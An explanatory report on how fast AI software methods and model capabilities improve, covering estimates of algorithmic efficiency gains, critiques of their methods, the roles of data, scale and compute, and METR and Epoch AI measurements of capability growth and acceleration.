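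They also estimated k from every model with known training compute, which gave only 2.7-fold a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods, so the calculation counts some of the benefit of better methods as a benefit of compute. A regression that estimated the effects of compute and release date together gave 20-fold, but those effects are similarly hard to separate.

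The most direct method is to pick a level of capability and track how the minimum compute needed to reach it falls over time. Reductions measured this way ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. Each trend line is based on a handful of models, so one unusual pair can distort it. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would imply a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

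MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a nonprofit that studies AI risk, uses the same approach with a different index of capability. Its high figure measures how quickly the compute that later developers need to match an existing ability falls. Better methods may not improve the best models that quickly, because a developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation.

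### Reasoning models and the 2026 estimates

None of these estimates fully captures improvements in post-training. Epoch AI tried to measure the most important one in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). The paper estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, a conventional OpenAI model, would have needed to match o1, the company's first reasoning model. It bases this estimate on how scores vary with pre-training compute among other models.

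The gain from reasoning models was about tenfold on three tests: GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH and Mock AIME (both competition mathematics). These subjects probably favour reasoning models, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The figure also excludes the extra inference compute that a reasoning model uses for each answer. It measures the gain from a single advance, not a yearly rate. If an advance this large came only once every three years, it would contribute a factor of about 2.2 a year to the overall rate.

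Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that software progress, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his estimate might change from day to day.

| Source | Models | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
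| OpenAI (2020) | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | none given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | about 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models tested on 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Overall judgement, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

The central estimates rise from row to row, but this doesn't show that progress has sped up. The later estimates cover different models and abilities, and include more of the training process. The last three also aren't independent, because Ho led the work on all of them.

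Comparisons of individual models tend to give lower rates. Ho's review cites gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison implies an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay whose author claims no expertise in training language models, gives one of the lower estimates. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the open-source project nanochat matched its performance for $73, about 600 times less. The essay attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100, part of which comes from better training data, works out to about 1.9-fold a year. However, GPT-2 was small by current standards, and better methods may save more in larger models.

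### When better labs choose different amounts of compute

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more basic objection to estimates based on published models. The formula behind the 2024 estimate assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given time, although some labs are better than others. Random differences would matter little, but a lab that knows how good its methods are can take that into account when deciding how much compute to use.

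Suppose that ten times the compute cuts a model's error by 20% with the same methods, and that a year of better methods does the same with the same compute. A year of software progress then has the same effect as ten times the compute. Suppose also that labs with weaker methods use more compute to compensate. One lab uses ten times as much as its rival, but its error is only 11% lower because its weaker methods cancel about half the benefit.

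A researcher who believes that both labs have equally good methods will conclude that ten times the compute cuts error by only 11%. At that rate, a 20% cut takes 100 times the compute, so the researcher will report that software improved 100-fold in a year, when the true figure is tenfold.

The bias can also make software progress look slower than it is. If the lab with the most compute also has the best methods, its error might be 36% lower than its rival's. The researcher will then credit the whole difference to compute and estimate that a year of software progress brings only about a threefold gain.

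Whitfill thinks the usual estimates could plausibly be too low or too high. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make the estimates too low. But a company with much better methods than its competitors may need less data to release the leading model, which would make the estimates too high.

He roughly estimates the size of the bias from β, which describes how steeply error falls as training text grows. Experiments that keep the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the fit to published models gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the effect of a passing year divided by β, so if the experiments are right, the 2024 paper overstated the rate by a factor of about nine.

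The factor of nine applies to the exponential growth rate. If it applied to the whole estimate, the computing power needed would halve every 6 years instead of every 8 months, a gain of only about 12% a year. Better chips would then have contributed more than better software.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues (2024), for example, attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations using the actual dates and dataset sizes from their study. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year and varied the correlation between a lab's methods and the size of its dataset. The usual method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed labs differ, so they show that the bias can be large but not how large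 it is.

Ho accepts much of the criticism, writing in his review for Epoch AI that the assumption of equal quality is clearly false and that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks the rate is several-fold a year, partly because different methods agree on it. But Whitfill warns that almost any estimate from published models can have this bias, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Whitfill hasn't concluded that progress is slow, either. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which he wrote with two co-authors, estimates threefold a year, with an interval of two- to 40-fold.

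Two of the estimates reduce the problem. The *Rosetta Stone* paper takes its slope from families of models built with the same methods, so differences between labs can't distort it. But the slope depends on just 12 models from one company, and the researchers have to assume that it holds for other developers' models.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used far more data in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression allows each major developer to use compute more or less efficiently than the others by a constant factor. The results confirm Whitfill's premise that developers differ. Microsoft, for example, appears to get about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and DeepSeek 2.3 times.

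After adjusting for these differences, progress common to all developers cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period. The midpoints of those parts are about 19 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year. This is close to the 2024 estimate and far above the 12% that Whitfill's correction would imply.

The regression doesn't remove the bias completely. Even among a single developer's models, the most efficient tenth use compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth. A company may well choose how much compute to give a model according to how promising its methods look. The 3.5-fold rate also leaves out improvements that only one developer has made, so total software progress could be faster. Whitfill suggests experiments that randomly assign compute or methods, but these would be very expensive at the scale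 of frontier models.

### Chips, spending and software

With a range of rates for software progress, the three sources of growth in effective compute can be compared. Of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI estimates, better chips provide 1.49-fold, and higher spending and longer runs about 3.4-fold. The share due to better chips is

chips' share = log(1.49) / log(5 × software progress)

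| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Better chips | Spending and longer runs | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 15% | 45% | 41% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 10% | 31% | 59% |

(Because of rounding, two of the rows add up to 101%.)

Better chips account for less than a quarter of the growth across these estimates of software progress, even though the estimates vary widely. The chips' share would be 7% if software improved 50-fold a year, the top of Ho's range, and 23% if it improved 12% a year, the rate that follows from Whitfill's correction. The balance between software and spending is much harder to determine, and spending contributes more than software if software improves only threefold a year.

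*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reaches a similar result with different figures. It multiplies annual gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms to get 11.25, which it rounds down to about tenfold a year. Hardware contributes 17% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

Mertens and colleagues find a much larger role for compute, attributing 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to the amount used in training. One reason is that the training compute of the top-scoring models in their data grew almost 5,000-fold in about two years, far faster than the usual trend. Software progress of several-fold a year is small by comparison.

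All these shares depend on the assumption that progress in chips, growth in spending and progress in software would each continue at the same rate if the others stopped. This is probably not quite true, because labs may decide how much compute to use based on how good their methods are, as Whitfill's objection illustrates. The same improvement can also be counted twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a new chip that handles less precise numbers, and engineers who adapt their training methods to use such numbers. The saving could be counted as a gain in hardware, software or both.

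If software progress itself depends on growth in compute, part of the 41% to 59% credited to software would disappear without more spending and better chips.

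## Would software progress continue without more computing power?

Software progress would probably continue if developers stopped increasing training compute, but it would be slower. Some of the best new methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the gain that researchers credit to software comes from using known methods on a larger scale. Better training data has also contributed a lot and may depend less on scale. Nobody knows how much slower progress would be, because most of the relevant experiments used very small models.

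### Removing improvements one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, looks for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. The team first ran ablations on a tiny Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one modern component with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

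Most components had little effect. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.67. Rescaling the signals inside the network before each processing step instead of after it cut it by a factor of 1.87, and a better way of encoding word order cut it by a factor of 1.44. Different schedules for how fast the model learns changed the result by less than 5%.

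These savings also overlap. The team compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a compute saving of 21.7 times, but the measured saving was only 7.9 times. For the components that changed after 2017, the predicted saving was 3.55 times and the measured saving was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing one part at a time can therefore exaggerate what each part contributes.

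The team didn't test every improvement. They used other studies to estimate a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each piece of text), up to 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into chunks. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, but 22,000 is still 290 times larger.

### Why some methods are worth more at larger scale

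The ablations compare models at the error that a Transformer reaches with only about 10^15 FLOP. A method can be worth much more in a larger run if it makes error fall faster as compute grows. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to each:

LSTM error = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer error = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

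C is training compute, and 1.9 is the error that would remain however large the model, because text is never fully predictable. Setting the two errors equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute C:

gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an error of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach an error of 4.4.

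Most other improvements showed no such effect. A Transformer without the post-2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so those components seem to help about equally at every scale.

The one other exception is how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Following the older advice wastes little compute in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but more and more as runs get larger. This estimate of the waste comes from formulas and assumes that developers followed first one rule and then the other, which the MIT team couldn't confirm.

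The team then extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the gain on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the gain, measured in doublings. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times as large as the total gain. Better data, many small inventions or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

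The total depends on where the extrapolation stops. In its review of the evidence, Epoch AI discusses an earlier version of the paper and reports a gain of over 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP.

### Rapid progress against one baseline, none against another

If a method's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of software progress depends on which older method researchers compare it with. Suppose developers keep training the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with increasing compute and invent nothing new. The table starts from a round figure for the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM and multiplies it by 2.4 at each step. A dense Transformer uses its whole network for every piece of text.

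| Training compute | Dense Transformer compared with LSTM | Mixture of experts compared with LSTM | Mixture of experts compared with dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 20 times | 40 times | 2 times |
| 10 times as much | 48 times | 96 times | 2 times |
| 100 times as much | 115 times | 230 times | 2 times |

Efficiency rises with every increase in compute when measured against the LSTM, but doesn't change when measured against the dense Transformer. For models on the historical path, whose compute grew about 4.1-fold a year, Gundlach and colleagues calculate software progress of about 63% a year relative to the LSTM and zero relative to the dense Transformer. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend could be right about the comparison with LSTMs, yet see no improvement over the methods developers already use.

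The same effect makes progress look slow for anyone with little compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the team estimates that better methods raised efficiency only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, which they compare with a 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. If the price-performance of chips grew only 30% a year, as an older Epoch estimate suggests, it would have risen about 18-fold over the eleven years, roughly the same as the gain from better methods. Small developers may have gained no more from better methods than from cheaper hardware, while those methods made the largest developers thousands of times more efficient.

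### How far tiny experiments can support this

The main weakness is that the experiments were small. The final runs took three days on eight chips, and the largest LSTM used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures depend on extending the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. The lines fit the measured points very well, but a small error in slope grows over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

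The LSTM's slope is also harder to trust than the Transformer's. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and the Transformer exponent here is close to what other studies found. They have done much less work on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought that an older optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, was inherently worse for Transformers, until a recent study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

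At intermediate scales, the results agree with other work. The team estimates that switching to Transformers produced a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. Ho and colleagues attributed a 60-fold gain to the same change, and a separate study found a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 FLOP. This agreement makes a large gain from Transformers credible, but it doesn't confirm how much the gain grew by 2023.

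Even a perfect extrapolation would cover only part of software progress. The experiments didn't vary the training data, and the study leaves out post-training and anything invented after 2023, including reasoning models. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that improvement, which suggests that software can get better while training compute stays roughly constant, at least for a while. However, developers were still adding compute for experiments and inference.

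### Better data and distillation

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, though they appeared almost six years apart. If software improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Epoch AI finds a gain that large hard to explain by design alone. Training data changed much more than design over those years.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains much of the gain. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite an almost identical design and training setup. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also cites developers' spending on data. Two suppliers of labelled data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had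 revenue of around $1 billion.

Millidge bases this argument on experience and examples, without measurements. He compares the newer models to a child whose parents have drilled them for an exam. If he is right, some of the apparent progress is better preparation for the abilities that benchmarks test, and a company whose work differs from the benchmarks might see less improvement.

Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same amount of compute. Patel and Han ran a small version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), which the Dwarkesh Podcast published. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more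 carefully filtered. They trained combinations of recipes and datasets with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold (1.51-fold a year) and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year). Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and dataset directly with those of 2025 and found a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is far less than the 44-fold given by multiplying 12.0 by 3.7, so, as in the MIT ablations, separate gains can't simply be multiplied.

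Patel and Han list several reasons not to apply the result to frontier models:

- Small models may benefit more from careful filtering because they can learn less. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality.
- Other benchmarks, such as coding tests, would reward different data. The Pile, a more varied dataset, did worse than the older OpenWebText here, probably because its scientific papers, code and legal texts helped little with these questions.
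- They could tune only a few training settings, so the estimates for recipes are less certain than the error bars suggest.
- They didn't test synthetic data or data from new sources. Most of their datasets are selections from the same collection of web pages, and developers can filter a fixed collection only so much.

They also think compute savings understate the value of better recipes. Much work on model design has made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into the memory of thousands of chips. An experiment with small models can't measure that benefit.

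Patel and Han's results don't contradict the MIT study, which measured how well models predict text from one fixed dataset. Patel and Han measured answers to test questions, which better data can improve much more. In an online discussion of Millidge's essay, a co-author of the MIT paper wrote that the team doesn't claim data accounts for the gap between its total and the 22,000-fold estimate. That estimate is also based on how well models predict text.

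Distilling a large model into a smaller one can save even more compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. But DistilBERT couldn't have existed without BERT, and the two together used 103% of BERT's original compute. Most estimates of software progress count only the small model, which makes this look like a 33-fold gain in efficiency. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it doesn't let a developer reach a new level of ability with the same compute. If nobody trained larger models, this source of savings would shrink.

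Distillation and synthetic data probably can't explain all the progress. Some researchers have tried to exclude models that used them and still found rapid gains. Epoch AI concludes that data and scale both matter but isn't sure that together they explain the measured rate.

Future gains from data may also be harder. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that past improvements mostly brought data closer to the quality of the best human work, through better filtering or by paying experts for examples. Going beyond that level means creating examples better than any that exist, which takes more thought and compute. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it. But data in many fields is already close to expert level, and if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

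### The compute needed to find new methods

Researchers also need compute to test new methods before using them in a large training run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, estimates how much. Barnett listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

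Many software improvements took little computing power to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, about 1/300 of the 2023 compute budget at which the MIT team estimates that Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no calculation, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers only had to check that they worked. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across chips, took hardware about as powerful as 50 of Nvidia's H100s.

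Barnett asked how many of the improvements researchers could have found under a cap on compute. They could have found about half with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't dramatically slow the discovery of new methods. Researchers might also adapt by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

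Discovery takes more compute than these figures suggest, because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that companies keep secret. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Compute requirements are also rising. If Barnett's trends continue, by 2028 the median improvement that needs a significant amount of calculation will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware requirement will be about 1,000 H100s. A compute cap that would have blocked few past discoveries could then block many more.

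Small experiments can also mislead researchers about which methods will work in large models. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. The MIT results suggest that researchers without access to large runs could also overlook good methods, because a method whose advantage grows with compute may look unimpressive in small experiments. More or better researchers might partly make up for a lack of compute, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites only one attempt to measure this and describes it as inconclusive.

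Under a strict compute cap on every training run, researchers could still have invented the Transformer, but they would have gained far less from it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers scale-dependence moderate evidence that the opposite policy, restricting research on new methods while compute keeps growing, would be ineffective. One likely reason is that developers would keep gaining more from the methods they already have.

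### Can hardware and software be counted separately?

The usual formula for effective compute treats hardware and software as separate causes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts it with an extreme alternative. Let A be the quality of the methods, T the training compute and C the resulting capability:

usual model: C = A × T

scale-dependent model: C = min(A, T) × T

In the usual model, doubling A always doubles C. In the alternative, better methods help only while A is smaller than T. Suppose T stays at 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 100 leaves C at 100. If T then rises to 100, C increases from 100 to 10,000, even though the methods haven't changed. An observer using the usual formula would calculate the quality of the methods as C/T, find that it had risen from 10 to 100, and report a tenfold gain in software.

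Real methods are less extreme than this, since the MIT study found a gain of about 20-fold even at 10^16 FLOP. Patel and Han's 1.57-fold yearly gain is also evidence against a complete halt, because it compares old and new methods at the same small scale.

Software progress may also depend less on scale in the future than it has in the past. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large models because compute was growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as some academic labs already do. No experiment has yet tested how much they would find.

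Forethought suggests that algorithms might improve half as fast if training compute stayed constant. This is a guess, but it shows that software's share of the growth in effective compute depends heavily on how the causes are counted. With software progress of tenfold a year, that share is 59% under the usual formula. If half of that depends on growing training compute, only about 29% of the growth comes from software alone. Another 29% requires both software progress and growing training compute, and dividing it between them would be arbitrary.

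The usual formula implies that effective compute would still grow tenfold a year if training compute stopped growing. If half of the doublings behind that growth were lost, effective compute would grow only about 3.2-fold a year. The slowdown would be larger if the halt in training compute growth also left researchers with less compute for experiments.

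## How fast do AI systems' abilities grow, and is the pace steady?

The best AI models have improved roughly twice as fast since 2024 as they did before, according to the two longest series of measurements. Publicly released models have improved at a fairly steady pace since then. One developer, Anthropic, may have sped up again since late 2025, but most of the evidence for this is secret. Both series consist mainly of tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming and mathematics, and models do much worse at work that takes judgement.

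### Combining many tests into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, in which Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on the same scale. Their formula links a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D to the model's score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

As a model's capability C rises, its score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve. The slope α differs between benchmarks and is high when the questions are about equally hard, because a small improvement then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. Researchers fit C, α and each benchmark's difficulty D to all the known scores. They can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

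Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the rate in the paper, the best models of the next three years will score 63%, 75% and 84%. Each gain is smaller than the last, although capability rises at a constant rate. The number of right answers for each wrong one grows by a factor of 1.7 every year.

A straight line on this scale still can't be compared with growth in transistor counts, because the scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI instead sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

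GPT-5 scores 66% higher than GPT-4 on the paper's scale, but only 20% higher on the ECI scale, where GPT-4 scores about 125. Because the percentage depends on the scale, neither figure is meaningful, and it makes no sense to ask when the ECI will double. Differences in points are more useful. GPT-5 is about 25 ECI points above GPT-4, and at the current rate of 14 points a year, the best models improve by that much in about 21 months.

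A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A company that mainly needs one of these abilities could easily pick the wrong model by relying on the index.

### Measuring ability in human working time

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures their abilities by time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs.

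METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation gets this number. METR uses more than a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear criteria for success. For most of them, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own checks of the task.

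METR then connects the model to a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its actions, and runs it six times on each task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* puts the number of runs in the original measurements at about eight. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. One way to write it is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

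The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. When GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore have helped with only some of the failures.

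Both formulas describe the same S-shaped curve, except that METR's measure of difficulty is the logarithm of human working time. This is why progress can look linear on the ECI and exponential on METR's chart. Ho and colleagues compared the two and found that, in minutes,

time horizon ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This formula, fitted to about 60% of the models that both datasets covered, explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. An increase of 0.55 in C over a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months.

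### From four minutes to a working week

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the last three rows from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 19 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
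| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

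The doubling time depends on which years and which tasks the trend covers:

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, larger set of January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, larger set of January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

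The 89-day doubling time is the fastest estimate, and it covers one of the shortest periods. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting error, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% but changed the longer trends little. Poleg, who charts METR's results file, lists a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the whole series. Most of these figures fit estimates of about four months for recent years, well below the original seven.

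### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A shorter doubling time in recent data could mean that progress has accelerated, or only that a few recent models did unusually well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

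Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, and a third allowed one bend, at the date that best fit the data. The other five steepened over time, ranging from a gentle logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. It fitted the curves to data up to a certain date, measured how far off they were over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. It measured error by root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight. The main conclusions stayed the same across four ways of selecting the data, which included counting only record-setting models or only the main releases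 from three companies.

On three of the four measures, the two separate lines fit best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the accelerating curves fit almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate. Two straight lines would mean that progress sped up once and has been steady since, while an accelerating curve would mean that it is still speeding up.

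METR found in its 2025 paper that a single exponential trend fitted the time horizon better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The paper's data ended in March 2025, when there were still few reasoning models to test.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't specifically trained them for this setting. This would support the view that progress sped up mainly in the skills developers chose to improve. However, the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI might have missed an acceleration.

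The *Rosetta Stone* paper also estimates when the pace changed. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the date, and the result was April 2024, when growth rose 1.95-fold, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is close to the 1.75-fold rise implied by the fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to four. But April was five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so either something else had already sped up progress or the method can't date the change that precisely.

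The method also produces many false positives. When the researchers ran it on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. The estimate from 2024 is believable mainly because other measures agree with it. Epoch AI's current figures, from November 2026, are also consistent with it. The best ECI score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

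Even if the change in 2024 was real, reasoning may not be its only cause. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers also began to use more inference compute and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts.

### A second acceleration at Anthropic

The ECI trend shows no clear sign of another change, but it covers only models that outsiders can test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also used results from Anthropic's unreleased models. METR's researchers worked at the company for 11 weeks and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before.

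The main evidence on whether the pace is steady comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, so the acceleration probably came from better methods or data. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but calls this number very uncertain.

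Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises several of METR's reasons for caution. Once METR allows for more than statistical error, the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more remarkable than it is. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treats these polls as very weak evidence.

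Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also doubt METR's independence because it needs the company's cooperation to do this work.

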